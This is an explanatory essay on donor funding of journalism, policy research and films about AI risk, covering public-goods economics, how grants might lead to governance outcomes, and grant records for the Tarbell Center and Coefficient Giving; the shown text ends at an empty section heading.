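# Philanthropic funding of journalism, policy research and cultural work on AI risk: the case for it and the evidence of its effects

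## What donors pay for, and what would count as success

Foundations and individual donors fund journalists, policy researchers, filmmakers and authors who examine the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, from AI-assisted bioterrorism and mass unemployment to systems that escape human control. The donors hope this work will lead to laws, treaties, inspections and binding rules for AI companies. They usually argue, on economic grounds, that readers, viewers and advertisers buy less of this work than would benefit society as a whole. Critics answer that much of it would exist anyway, that donors slant it towards their own opinions, and that governments act when something goes wrong, regardless of what foundations have funded.

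### A reporter, a draft treaty and a film

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit founded in 2022, runs a *newsroom fellowship*, a placement in which an outside body pays a reporter who works under the host outlet's editors. According to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page, fellows take a three-month remote course and then work as reporters in a newsroom from September to May, most of them on salaries between $75,000 and $120,000. TIME's author page *Tharin Pillay* describes Pillay as an editorial fellow supported by Tarbell. For *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, Tani (2025) spoke to people familiar with the placements at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media. They stressed that the outlets' own editors, not Tarbell, direct the fellows, though none would discuss the arrangement on the record. Tarbell describes its side of the arrangement as an *editorial firewall*,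 a rule that keeps funders out of decisions about what an outlet covers and how.

Tarbell also pays for individual stories. SEJ's *DEADLINE*, a 2026 notice from the Society of Environmental Journalists, advertised Tarbell grants of $1,000 to $20,000 for freelancers and staff reporters. In October 2026, the center announced a larger programme to fund newsrooms directly (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*).

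For policy research, the example is a treaty that no government has asked for. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit funded by donations, published a *treaty framework*, which is a detailed proposal for an international agreement, including its duties, thresholds, verification, institutions and penalties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, contains fifteen draft articles that would bar the United States and China, and later other countries, from building AI that outperforms people across the board. In its *Summary* (2026), MIRI concedes that governments will probably not adopt the text as things stand, but suggests that a crisis, a surge of public support or a better understanding of the danger among policymakers might change that. The researchers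 therefore wrote the draft for conditions that may never arise, though journalists and filmmakers try to bring about two of them, public support and better understanding among policymakers.

In 2025 the makers of *Making God*, a documentary about AI risk, appealed for money on Manifund, a website where donors pick charitable projects to support. They had secured interviews with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the computer scientists behind modern AI, who both now warn about it, and they wanted a full crew (Manifund's *Geoffrey Hinton & Yoshua Bengio Interviews Secured, Funding Still Needed*). They forecast 8 million viewers in a conservative scenario and more than 25 million in an optimistic one, assuming in both that a streaming service would buy the film after a festival run. The three festivals they named accept, by their own figures, 1 to 3 percent of entries. If the film needed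 to get into one of the three to be sold, and each had an independent 3 percent chance of accepting it, its chance of getting into at least one was about 9 percent. Allowing for those odds reduces the conservative forecast to an average of roughly 700,000 viewers. A film with Hinton and Bengio in it may well have a better chance than that, and streaming services do buy films that no festival has shown.

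From here on, *funded work* means journalism, policy research and cultural work on AI risk that donors pay for, wholly or in part.

### The economist's vocabulary

A *public good* is something that one person can use without leaving less for others (it is *non-rival*) and that is hard to withhold from people who haven't paid (it is *non-excludable*). News that a company skipped a safety test is non-rival, unlike a sandwich, because a million people can learn it without using it up. A cinema showing is excludable, because staff can turn away people without tickets at the door.

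Some funded work fits this definition better than other work. Anyone can read MIRI's draft for free, so it is close to a pure public good. A newspaper can put an exposé behind a paywall, but copyright protects only the wording, so competitors can report the facts within the hour. A subscription service can keep anyone who doesn't pay from watching a documentary, which weakens the economic case for subsidising films unless the benefit reaches people who never watch them.

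Such a benefit would be an *externality*, a benefit or harm to people who are neither buyers nor sellers in the sale. Factory smoke is the textbook example of a harmful one. For a beneficial one, suppose a newspaper's subscribers pay for an investigation, and a regulator who reads it makes an AI company fix a dangerous product. Everyone the product might have hurt benefits, though most of them never bought the paper.

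People who take such a benefit and let others pay for it are *free-riding*. Ten insurers might each save money if somebody worked out how to check that AI companies obey a limit on training. Each does best if another insurer pays for the research, so quite possibly none of them does. A donor who steps in is then paying for research that all ten left to someone else.

None of this guarantees that a particular grant achieves anything. *Additionality* is the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the grant. Suppose a donor pays the salary of a reporter whom a newspaper was about to hire anyway. None of her stories is additional, however good they are, because the donor has in effect given the newspaper a year's salary to spend on something else.

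It is hard to judge from the outside whether a newsroom would have created a funded job anyway. The Tarbell Center argues that newsrooms short of money neglect expensive investigations. *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, a hostile article in the conservative Washington Examiner, includes a detail that fits this claim: NBC News took on a Tarbell fellow a month before it announced major layoffs in October 2025. NBC probably would not have created the job itself, so the fellowship seems to have added one. But Tani reports that critics of the fellowship regard the fellows as free labour. If a fellow lets an editor do without a reporter on the newsroom's own payroll, the net gain is smaller, perhaps zero.

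Donors to films face the same problem. Who Let The Docs Out, a nonprofit run by filmmakers, opened a fund in spring 2026, arguing that emotionally strong documentaries about real AI technology are still rare. It offers $8,000 grants for the earliest stage of a project, such as travel to find contributors or a test shoot. That same spring, the commercial distributor Focus Features had its own documentary on the subject, *The AI Doc* (2026), from Academy Award-winning filmmakers. Donors can therefore no longer assume that nobody else would bring such a film to a paying audience, although one film does not make the genre crowded.

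### From the grant to the enforced decision

The Tarbell Center tells prospective fellows that journalists can lead the public debate on AI, drive engagement with policy proposals and hold the major AI companies accountable. A good deal has to happen between a donor's cheque and an accountable company, and every claim of success depends on the whole sequence:

1. **Grant.** A donor pays.
2. **Work produced.** The reporter, researcher or filmmaker finishes something.
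3. **Audience reached.** People whose opinion bears on the decision see it.
4. **Belief or agenda changed.** Those people change their minds, or move the subject up the list of things to deal with.
5. **Decision changed.** A legislature, ministry, regulator, court or company decides something it would not otherwise have decided.
6. **Decision enforced.** Somebody makes it stick.

Some work can succeed with a small audience. A treaty draft might need to reach only a few dozen negotiators and their advisers, whereas a film that works through public opinion needs millions of viewers.

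Here is an invented case. A foundation gives a newspaper $150,000 for a six-month investigation of an AI company, Marlow Systems. The reporters obtain internal emails and establish that Marlow released a model before its own staff had finished testing whether it could help someone make a pathogen. Two million people read the story. In Marlow's home state, support for compulsory testing rises from 54 to 66 percent, and three state senators wave the article about at a hearing and introduce a bill. Up to this point everything has worked. Then Marlow's lobbyists persuade the committee chair that federal rules are on the way, the chair never schedules a vote, and the session ends. Marlow carries on as before. The foundation's annual report can truthfully mention two million readers, a swing of 12 points, a hearing and a bill, and no decision has changed. (Had the bill become law, and had the legislature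 then given the state's inspectors no budget, the chain would have snapped at enforcement instead.)

The probabilities along the chain multiply. If each of the five steps after the donor pays has an even chance of happening, given that the one before it happened, the whole chain holds one time in 32, or about 3 percent of the time. Real chances will vary from step to step, but they still multiply, so a bigger audience may do little for a project whose main obstacle is a committee chair.

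Additionality comes in again at the far end. What the donor buys is a difference between two probabilities:

P(decision | grant) − P(decision | no grant)

Suppose Marlow's bill had a 30 percent chance of passing without the investigation and a 34 percent chance with it. The investigation raised the bill's chances by four percentage points. In about 30 of every 34 cases where the bill passes, it would have passed anyway, so "our reporting led to the law" would greatly overstate the investigation's effect, though people will be tempted to say it if the bill passes. The four-point increase may still be worth the money if the law matters enough.

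### What counts as an outcome

A *governance outcome* is a change in a law, a treaty, an official decision, enforcement or a company's binding practice. Examples include a regulator's order, a fine, and a testing rule that a company has written into its contracts and cannot drop at will. The change need not be an improvement, so a clumsy law counts. Whether it makes anyone safer is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

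*Output* is what the grant produces, such as articles, reports and films. *Reach* is how many people come across it, which funders and grantees measure in views, subscribers and citations. People report these numbers mostly because they are the ones available. In its appeal on Manifund, the Tarbell Center set out to support 10,000 high-quality stories by 2030 and to take its publication *Transformer* from 6,000 subscribers to more than 40,000. It pointed to citations in the *New York Times*, *Politico* and the *Financial Times* as a sign of *Transformer*'s influence. The makers of *Making God* listed viewership first among the measures they planned to track. These are sensible targets for a publisher or a film producer, but a reader may be unmoved by an article, a citation may come from somebody who disagrees, and some of the 10,000 stories would have run without Tarbell.

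In August 2025, *TIME* reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking international pledges on safety. Google had released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, published a first, thin safety document 22 days later and added the details of specific evaluations only on April 28. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. The signatures are decent evidence that the subject had reached some legislators' agenda, but they are not a governance outcome, because Google was not obliged to act on the letter. The article did not prompt the letter either, because the campaign group PauseAI UK gave *TIME* the signed letter before publication. Google's original pledge was also voluntary, so it falls short of a binding practice. It would have counted as a governance outcome if Parliament had then made such safety reports compulsory.

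One can fairly object that this standard is too strict. Laws are rare and slow, and a funder who waits for one may learn nothing for years. A company that expects a reporter to call may behave better before anything is published, leaving no law or article as evidence. A donor may also consider an informed public worth paying for in its own right. Counts of output and reach are still useful as early warnings of failure. A film that nobody watched cannot have changed minds, and the donor can find that out within a month, but a large audience shows only that the project has not failed yet.

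### What each kind of evidence can show

*Economic theory* can help a donor judge, before making a grant, whether there is a gap to fill. Assumptions about what people want and what sellers can charge for can give good reason to expect too little investigative reporting in general. But the theory can't establish that a particular grant fills the gap, let alone that filling it changes a law.

*Grant records*, such as tax filings, foundations' databases and recipients' own lists, show who paid whom, how much and when. The dates can help in judging a grant's effect, since a donor who gave after a film had found its distributor probably added little. But the records don't show what would have happened without the grant, and they are published late. When the Washington Examiner looked for the Future of Life Institute's gift to Tarbell, the institute's latest tax filing ran only to the end of 2023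 and did not include it.

*Content studies* classify articles or films by topic, tone and choice of sources. Researchers can compare funded and unfunded reporters at the same outlets to see whether funding is associated with different coverage. It is harder to tell whether the funding caused the difference, because reporters who apply for an AI fellowship may already have been worried about AI. Content studies also don't measure how readers responded to the coverage.

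A *natural experiment* can measure effects on real decisions. It estimates a causal effect from a change that nobody assigned for research, such as a newspaper closing. The researcher compares what a town's officials do after the local paper folds with what officials do in similar towns that kept theirs. Papers tend to fold in places already in trouble, so the researcher has to make the case that both groups of towns were following the same trends beforehand. The findings also may not apply to grants for AI journalism, because losing the only reporter at city hall is very different from gaining one more AI reporter at Bloomberg.

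A *randomised experiment* assigns people, places or outlets by chance to receive something or not. The groups are then alike on average in every other respect, so if they later differ by more than luck would explain, what they received caused the difference. A simple experiment on AI risk shows half of a group a video about the danger, shows the other half something unrelated, and asks everyone the same questions. This gives a firm answer about belief, but often only a few minutes after viewing, and among people whom the researchers paid to watch. It doesn't show whether they would have watched the video at home, or whether a senator would notice that they had changed their minds. With more effort, researchers can randomise what officials or news outlets receive, but they can't randomise treaties.

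That leaves the decision and its enforcement, where there may be only one law to explain. *Process tracing* means following one case step by step through documents and testimony to test what caused the result. The researcher looks for evidence that fits one explanation but not its rivals. For example, if a think tank's report shaped a bill, the drafters must have seen the report before they wrote. A bill older than the report would rule out the claim, while proof that the drafters had a copy would only leave it possible. Finding whole sentences of the report in the bill would be stronger evidence, because they would be far harder to explain in any other way.

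Events should also be treated as a rival cause. If a crisis pushed governments towards something like MIRI's treaty, a researcher would have to separate the effect of the crisis, which made states want an agreement, from the effect of the draft, which may have determined what the agreement contained. Witnesses can help, but advocates have reasons to exaggerate their part and officials have reasons to deny that anyone influenced them. Researchers also prefer to trace cases that ended in a law, so even many convincing case studies give little idea of how often funded work has no effect.

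## Economic theory: why buyers pay too little for this work

Donors who pay for AI journalism or treaty research need some reason to think that ordinary buyers won't. The usual one goes back to a very short paper, "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure", which the American economist Paul Samuelson published in 1954. His rule for a public good is to add up what everybody would give for a little more of it, compare the total with what a little more would cost, and keep producing until the two are equal:

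MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

MB₁ is the marginal benefit to the first person, meaning the most she would give up for slightly more of the good. There are n people, and MC is the marginal cost, or what that increase costs to produce. Five people can all read the same news story, so we add up what it is worth to each of them. Only one person can eat a whole sandwich, so if it costs $5 to make, somebody has to value it at $5, even if five people would each pay $1 for a whole one.

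### A story worth $1 million that loses $80,000

Suppose a newspaper could spend $100,000 finding out whether an AI company tests its models as thoroughly as it claims. The investigation would lead to safer products or better rules that benefit a million people by $1 each, or $1 million in total. It would bring in $20,000 in new subscriptions. Society would gain a net $900,000, but the publisher would lose $80,000, so no publisher that has to cover its costs will fund it.

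This publisher collects two cents for every dollar of benefit, so a $100,000 investigation breaks even only if it produces $5 million in benefits, or 50 times its cost. An investigation worth between one and 50 times its cost loses the newspaper money even though society gains more than the work costs. A donor could make this one viable by covering its $80,000 shortfall.

Samuelson's rule also implies a point at which the donor should stop funding investigations. Suppose reporters find the worst abuses first, so a second investigation would be worth $400,000, a third $100,000 and a fourth $30,000. If each costs $100,000, the efficient number is three. A fourth would cost $70,000 more than it is worth, however good the reporting is.

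The newspaper can't ask each of the million people for a dollar, because anyone who expects to benefit regardless has a reason to say the story is worth nothing to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the example of Bob and Sally, who each value a radio station at 100 when it costs 150 to set up. If they split the cost, each comes out 25 ahead. But Bob does better by not paying, whatever Sally does. If she pays, he gains 100 instead of 25, and if she doesn't, he breaks even instead of losing 50. The same is true for Sally, so they end up with no station, though both wanted one. Samuelson, in *Diagrammatic Exposition of a Theory of Public Expenditure*, a follow-up to the 1954 paper, claimed to have shown that no decentralised market or voting system could reach the efficient amount of a public good.

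A paywall makes some people pay, but it is wasteful. Once the story exists, serving one more reader costs almost nothing, so turning away someone who values it at 50 cents loses 50 cents of benefit.

Taxes are the textbook remedy, but they can distort people's choices, for example by discouraging them from working. Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, points out that the rule holds in its simple form only if the taxes that pay for the good don't do this. Donations mostly avoid this problem because they are voluntary.

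### Journalism

Nobody can own a fact, so rivals can take over an outlet's story. Cagé, Hervé and Viaud (2020) argue in *The Production of Information in an Online World* that this may give the outlet less reason to do original reporting. They gathered everything that French news media put online in 2013 and found that other outlets reproduced a quarter of the stories in under four minutes, often with a good deal of outright copying.

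The outlet that breaks a story also bears most of the cost. The Stanford economist James Hamilton, who has written two books on the economics of news, uses investigative reporters' own definition of their work: original stories, of substance to the community, that somebody is trying to keep secret. Each part of that definition is a reason the work loses money, as he explained to ProMarket, a blog connected with the Stigler Center. An original story has a fixed cost, which is the same for ten readers or ten million. A story of substance may change a law, which then benefits people who never read the paper. Secrecy adds months of fighting for documents, because a company that skipped a safety test won't talk to reporters the way a studio promoting a film will.

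Hamilton gave an example in Columbia Journalism Review's *Book aims to pin down economic return on investigative reporting* (2017). In 2008 the *News and Observer*, a North Carolina newspaper, spent six months and $216,500 on a series about the state's failing probation system. The reforms that followed applied statewide, but only 6 percent of the state's households paid for the printed paper. Hamilton estimated that the benefits were hundreds of times the cost, but the paper had no way to charge for them.

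Reporters also spend money on stories that come to nothing. If it costs $25,000 to check a lead and one lead in four holds up, each published investigation costs $100,000 on average. A 5 percent chance of a lawsuit that costs $1 million to fight would add $50,000 to the expected cost. A large newspaper can spread such risks over dozens of projects, but a freelancer with one story can't. An outlet that repeats the story the next morning pays for none of the failed leads.

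Some outlets also sell advertising or license articles to the companies they would be investigating. Suppose a licence brings in $5 million, and publishing a story raises the chance of losing it by two percentage points. That adds $100,000 in expected losses, which at least doubles the story's cost to the outlet. This gives owners a motive to avoid the story, though we would need evidence to know whether editors act on it.

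Readers' demand for this kind of story is weak too. The explanation that Hamilton, in *All the News That's Fit to Sell*, relies on comes from the political economist Anthony Downs, who in 1957 listed four reasons for wanting information. People want it to choose what to buy, to do their jobs, to entertain themselves and to decide how to vote. For the first three, anyone who doesn't get the information misses out. If you don't look up the cinema times, you miss the film. Voting is different, because one vote almost never decides an election. Downs's formula for what a voter gains by becoming informed is:

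(benefit of the better candidate) × (increase in the chance of picking that candidate) × (chance that one vote decides the election) − (cost of becoming informed)

Suppose the better candidate's AI policy is worth $10,000 to a voter, reading up on it makes her 10 percentage points more likely to choose correctly, and her vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the result. Reading up is then worth a hundredth of a cent to her, and it takes her an evening. Downs called the decision not to read up *rational ignorance*. Wink, in published notes on Hamilton's book, highlights the consequence for newsrooms: "Rational ignorance among consumers generates rational omissions among reporters."

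Plenty of people follow politics anyway, and Hamilton gives three reasons: duty, diversion and drama. Some people think citizens ought to be informed. A few, about 1 percent of Americans by his estimate, enjoy C-SPAN, the channel that broadcasts Congress, as much as sport. Many more will follow a scandal or a close race. If he is right, AI coverage should be lopsided, because readers will pay for chatbot reviews, advice on using chatbots at work and news of feuds between chief executives, but will pay much less to learn what a testing law should require, even though a bad law could harm them more than a bad chatbot.

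People who make policy or try to influence it do buy detailed political news. They need it for their jobs, Hamilton told Nieman Lab, much as an engineer needs a technical manual. He told ProMarket of clients who pay $100,000 a year for a former Federal Reserve official's newsletter. Across a set of federal agencies, he found that freedom-of-information requests from local newspapers had fallen by half, while those from Bloomberg and specialist outlets had risen by 40 percent. So an AI company's lobbyist can probably buy good reporting on an AI bill, while the people the bill is meant to protect hear about it late or never.

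For much of the twentieth century, newspapers paid for investigations out of advertising income. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar arrangement for British lighthouses. Nobody could charge a passing ship for the light, but harbours could charge ships that docked, so shipowners paid for the lighthouses through port dues. According to Shafer (2017), in *Where Did All the Investigative Journalism Go?*, investigations flourished while the press had a near-monopoly on advertising, and stalled once cable television and the web took a share and the recession of 2008–09 arrived. The encyclopedia also explains why such arrangements are fragile, using the example of a shopping centre with free parking. A rival next door can let its customers park at the centre, spend nothing on parking, and charge less for the same goods. A website that sells advertising but employs no reporters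 has a similar advantage over a newspaper that pays for investigations.

### Policy research

Research on laws and treaties has a further problem, which Kenneth Arrow identified in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Buyers don't know what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they have got it for free. Suppose a researcher tells a foreign ministry that she has worked out how inspectors could detect a hidden data centre, and wants $200,000 for the method. Once she explains it, the ministry no longer needs to pay her, but until she does, it has to guess what the method is worth. Arrow thought buyers in that position would go by the average value of similar information in the past. If most think-tank reports have been useless to the ministry, it will offer her little, even if her method is good.

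Patents solve part of this problem for a new drug, but they don't help someone who drafts a good treaty clause. Arrow also expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research, whose results are useful mainly for doing more research. Much early work on AI treaties is like this. For example, a method for measuring how much computing power a data centre has used doesn't control anything by itself, but nobody can write a sensible limit without one.

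Companies and governments buy a great deal of policy research, most of it about their own position. An AI company will pay for a study of how a bill would affect its costs, because it keeps the savings if the study helps to defeat or amend the bill. A defence ministry will pay to learn what it or a rival could hide from inspectors. The economist Luigi Zingales, quoted in ProMarket, similarly observed that everybody benefits from competitive markets but nobody benefits enough to lobby for them, while individual businesses lobby hard for themselves.

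A workable treaty design is even harder to fund, because its benefits cross borders. Say it costs $2 million to produce and is worth $1 million to each of 50 countries. Its total value is 25 times its cost, but no country would pay for it alone. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017) argued that preventing disasters that could wipe out humanity is a global public good, so individual nations will tend to spend too little on it. The Australian minister Andrew Leigh made a similar case in a lecture that the Australian Treasury (2026) published, with advanced AI as his first example. He added that people who haven't been born yet would gain the most from avoiding extinction but can't pay anyone to prevent it.

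The even split is an important assumption. If one large country stood to gain $10 million from the design, it could pay the whole $2 million and still be $8 million better off. But it would probably want a design that suited it, and other governments would have good reason to distrust the result. A neutral design that several rivals could accept is the research least likely to find a buyer.

### Films and books

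Cinemas and bookshops can charge everyone they serve, so most of these problems don't apply to films and books. Economists call a cinema showing a *club good*, because it is non-rival but excludable. James Cameron did not need a charitable grant to make *The Terminator* (1984), in which a military AI sets out to exterminate humanity. Serious documentaries can find commercial distributors too, as *The AI Doc* did.

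Studios choose films by what ticket buyers will pay, which leaves out any effect on everybody else. In an invented example, a thriller about a murderous AI costs $10 million to make, earns $12 million, and has no effect on people who don't see it. A documentary about how AI companies test their products costs $1 million and earns $700,000, but it leads some viewers to press for a sensible law, which is worth $2 million to people who never saw the film. Society would be better off with both films, but the studio makes only the thriller. A donor could get the documentary made by covering its $300,000 loss.

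The conclusion depends entirely on the $2 million figure, which is a guess about what viewers do after watching the documentary. If the documentary persuades nobody, it simply loses $300,000.

People can't fully judge a film before seeing it, or a news story before reading it. Hamilton argues that news outlets deal with this by promoting familiar presenters, who stay the same when the news changes. Studios have similar reasons to rely on stars and familiar plots, and a film about an armed robot is a safer bet for them than one about a badly designed safety test. Donors might therefore do the most good by funding films that lack these selling points. They could also pay to make an existing film free, since one more online viewer costs almost nothing and the price keeps some people away.

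### Objections

AI risk helps sell cinema tickets, books and subscriptions, and it gives newspapers a steady supply of the dramatic stories they depend on. Hamilton himself lists several reasons why commercial outlets still investigate: a large readership to share the cost, an owner who will give up some profit to do the right thing, a newsroom whose morale depends on it, and above all the need to offer something that competitors don't have. Poynter (2016), reviewing his book, concluded that investigations may be a business asset. Cagé and colleagues also found that outlets with original stories tend to attract more visitors. In the 2017 working version of their study, only 32.6 percent of online content was original, but it accounted for 57.8 percent of what people read. They calculated that an outlet's reputation for original work offsets about 40 percent of the damage from copying.

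These findings show that markets produce some of this work, as do Hollywood's films about AI. But 60 percent of the damage remains, and that estimate uses French data from years before readers could ask a chatbot to summarise another outlet's scoop. Reputation also earns a publisher nothing from people who benefit from its work but never visit its site. The objection does mean that a donor has to explain why a particular story or film has no buyer.

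Other critics think there is already too much AI-risk content, or too much of the wrong sort. Hamilton's earlier book on television violence gives them a respectable theory. It treats the violence as a form of pollution, because broadcasters and advertisers profit from it while the rest of society bears the harm. False alarms about AI could work the same way. An outlet that exaggerates a danger gains readers, while everyone else is left with needless panic and possibly a bad law. Careful checking has the opposite problem. It costs as much as an investigation, and if it finds nothing wrong, hardly anyone will pay to read the result.

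This objection is awkward for donors who fund work on AI risk because it worries them. The argument for subsidising reporting still holds, but the subsidy should go to slow, undramatic work, including work that finds a feared danger to be small, since the theory gives no reason to prefer alarming conclusions.

Governments and universities pay for public goods too. Adam Smith counted it among the duties of the state to maintain works that benefit society but would never repay a private investor, and Arrow observed that universities, governments and private individuals had always carried out most basic research. If a university would have produced a study next year anyway, a donor who pays for it now only makes it available a year sooner. But public funders also leave gaps. Arrow cites his colleague C. J. Hitch, who thought governments were biased against risky projects. Governments also have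 a reason not to pay reporters to investigate them. And few ministries will commission a draft treaty that would forbid what their own country's companies are doing, which may be why MIRI's draft came from a nonprofit.

Even where a gap exists, a grant can cause other people to give less, which economists call *crowding out*. In the best-known estimates, which concern American public radio, each dollar of government money reduced private contributions by 12 to 19 cents, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. At that rate, a $100,000 grant would increase total funding by $81,000 to $88,000. But those studies measured how listeners react to government spending, so they are a poor guide to newsrooms, where a funded reporter may replace a hire the editor had already planned. A gift can also lead other people to give more. In an experiment during a public radio station's on-air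 fundraising campaign, callers pledged more after hearing of another donor's large gift.

A less obvious kind of crowding out affects commercial competitors. A free newsletter on AI policy, paid for by a foundation, may take readers from one that charges. According to the encyclopedia, some have suggested that certain goods are public only because governments provide them free, which leaves little reason to find ways of charging for them. Donors could likewise discourage others from trying to charge for this work, then cite the lack of paying customers to justify their grants. Theory can't settle how often any of this happens, and the answer could well differ between a local newspaper and Bloomberg.

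People also free-ride less than the simple theory predicts. In laboratory games where each player can keep some money or put it into a common pot, total contributions typically reach 40 to 60 percent of the amount that would be best for the group, although they fall as the game goes on. Outside the laboratory, some readers support a newspaper because they think they should, and donors pay for things others will enjoy. The shortfall is therefore smaller than you would expect from Bob and Sally's story, but it doesn't disappear.

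The most serious objection to this arithmetic is that some of the benefits added up under Samuelson's rule may be negative. Suppose the $100,000 investigation leads to a rule that delays a useful medical product. If 900,000 people gain $1 each and 100,000 patients lose $10 each, the total is minus $100,000, and the investigation isn't worth doing even if it costs nothing. Similarly, people who expect AI to cure diseases soon will assign a very different value to a treaty that stops its development than people who expect it to kill everyone. Both groups can apply Samuelson's rule, but economic theory provides no way to determine whose numbers are right.

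### Which projects should lack buyers

If the theory is roughly correct, donors should find little to fund where the people who benefit can be charged for the work. Funding gaps should be largest where most of the benefits go to people other than the buyers.

| Project | Who would pay for it | What the theory predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Review of a new chatbot | Readers choosing a product | Enough without donors |
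| Detailed newsletter on AI bills | Lobbyists, investors, officials | Enough for insiders, at a high price |
| Thriller about a murderous AI | Ticket buyers | Enough without donors |
| Documentary on how companies test AI | Some viewers | Too little, if it benefits people who never watch it |
| Long investigation of an AI company | Some subscribers | Too little |
| Careful check of an alarming claim | Very few readers | Too little, especially if the claim proves false |
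| Neutral method for verifying a treaty | Hardly anyone | Almost none |

Arrow concluded that to get the right amount of research, a government or some other body not guided by profit and loss would have to finance it. He saw that this body would then struggle to decide how much to spend and how to spend it well. Unlike a publisher, which goes bankrupt if it keeps choosing stories nobody wants, a foundation can keep choosing reports nobody needs for as long as its endowment lasts. The best Arrow could suggest was to estimate future returns from past ones, and he expected even that to be very hard.

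Donors also have opinions. Hamilton lists motives for producing information about public affairs, and assigns nonprofits the wish to change how others think about the world. That wish may lead a donor to exactly the story that the market neglects, or to the one that best supports what the donor already believes. Nobody can distinguish the two from the publisher's accounts, because an investigation worth $1 to each of a million people and one worth nothing to anybody can both cost $100,000, bring in $20,000 and lose $80,000.

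## Grant records: who pays, how much, and whether the money adds anything

Most philanthropic money for AI safety comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), Coefficient gave $409 million in 2025 and is allocating $1 billion to catastrophic risks in 2026. The bulletin's 2025 figures for all funders add up to about $566 million, which makes Coefficient's share 72 percent. The expected total for 2026 is about $1.85 billion. Both totals count some dollars twice because funders pass money to one another.

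The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises giving for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Moskovitz joined him as a second funder in 2026. In its 2026 Main Round, SFF recommended $63.13 million for 114 organisations, more than its estimate of $14 million to $28 million.

Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the fortunes of Tallinn and Moskovitz depend heavily on AI. If so, a crash in the value of AI companies would leave both donors with less money to fund reporting on those companies.

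### How much reaches journalism and policy

Manifund also runs Trace, a public database of AI safety grants. By late August 2026 it covered $2.8 billion and more than 4,500 grants going back to 2003, according to *Announcing Trace*. Users can sort the grants by cause, but Manifund warns that AI assigns most of the cause labels and may get them wrong. Trace lists an $807,000 gift to the Tarbell Center for general support under "training pipelines", and small donations to the same organisation under "advocacy". This makes it hard to work out total journalism funding from the labels.

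Some of the amounts are also guesses. When a funder doesn't report its donations, Manifund estimates them, in the spirit of the essay "If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics". Trace has a total of $47 million for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools several donors' money, but itemises only 9 percent of that total.

Tarbell is the main recipient of journalism funding, so its share is a starting point for a rough estimate of journalism's share. The $26 million that Trace records for Tarbell is about 0.9 percent of the $2.8 billion. In SFF's 2026 round, Tarbell's $807,000 was 1.3 percent of the recommended total. Other recipients would raise journalism's share, perhaps to 2 percent, but it is very unlikely to reach 10 percent.

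Policy research is harder to separate out. Coefficient says it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building, which means recruiting and training people to work on the problem. Subtracting that from the $409 million in its public grant lists leaves $58 million, or 14 percent, for everything else, including policy. This estimate is unreliable because the lists omit some large grants and probably include some work on dangers other than AI. The field-building money may also include journalism, since Open Philanthropy classed its grant to the Tarbell Fellowship as growing the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks.

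Smaller funders can spend a larger share of their grants on communication. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 grants totaled $7.08 million, of which $1 million, or 14 percent, went to the media company HITRECORD.

A fair guess from these figures is that journalism, policy and communication together receive 10 to 20 percent of AI safety philanthropy, or about $57 million to $113 million in 2025, though the true share could easily lie outside that range. In July 2026 Coefficient announced a $160 million grant to Resolution, an AI safety organisation, which is six times the total Trace records for Tarbell since 2022.

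### The Tarbell Center's money

Trace's page on the Tarbell Center lists 17 grants from 11 funders, totaling $25,993,457. Coefficient gave $23.1 million of this, or 89 percent, in five grants. Tallinn gave $2.11 million, the EA Infrastructure Fund $593,334 and the Future of Life Institute $150,000. The other seven funders gave about $39,000 between them. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Moskovitz and Tuna, so they and Tallinn probably account for well over four-fifths of Tarbell's recorded income.

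Trace's list of the Tarbell Center's funders is incomplete. A civic technology directory names several others, including ACX Grants, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation. The directory doesn't give amounts, but even a few hundred thousand dollars from each would barely reduce Coefficient's share.

Press reports in August 2026 put Coefficient's support at $4.7 million, which is $18.4 million less than Trace's total. Most likely, the reporters missed a large recent grant, because Coefficient often adds grants to its public database some time after making them. Trace's chart of Tarbell's income by year also has a scale that runs to $20 million, which suggests that most of the money arrived in a single year. If so, Tarbell had received less than $8 million before that grant, and its recorded income then more than tripled. Alternatively, the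 reporters may have counted only some of the grants.

The recorded amount of a grant can also change. Open Philanthropy first listed $575,000 for Training for Good, the nonprofit that received the money for the Tarbell Fellowship. Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good — Operating Costs and Tarbell Fellowship* lists $999,000 and notes that the amount changed in February 2025. A reporter relying on the old page would have understated the grant by more than two-fifths, and one searching only for recipients with "Tarbell" in their names would have missed it.

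Until 2026 Tarbell gave little of its money to other people's projects. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* that its small reporting grants came to about $400,000 over four years. In October 2026 it announced a $10 million programme, 25 times that amount. Most grants will be between $50,000 and $500,000, although Tarbell may award several million dollars to selected projects. The money is for both mainstream and independent coverage, according to Tani (2026) in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*.

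Both of the first grants involve National Public Radio (NPR), the American public broadcaster. Its Power and Influence team receives $250,000, and $480,000 goes to *Machine Gods*, a video podcast that Kevin Roose and Casey Newton are making with NPR. The two grants account for 7 percent of the $10 million, and newsrooms have until December 11 to apply for the rest. According to Roush, Tarbell's priorities include investigations of leading AI companies, lobbying and campaign finance, reports of AI incidents, and AI in China. It also wants explainers and stories about AI's potential to transform society.

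### Other donors, and the AI companies themselves

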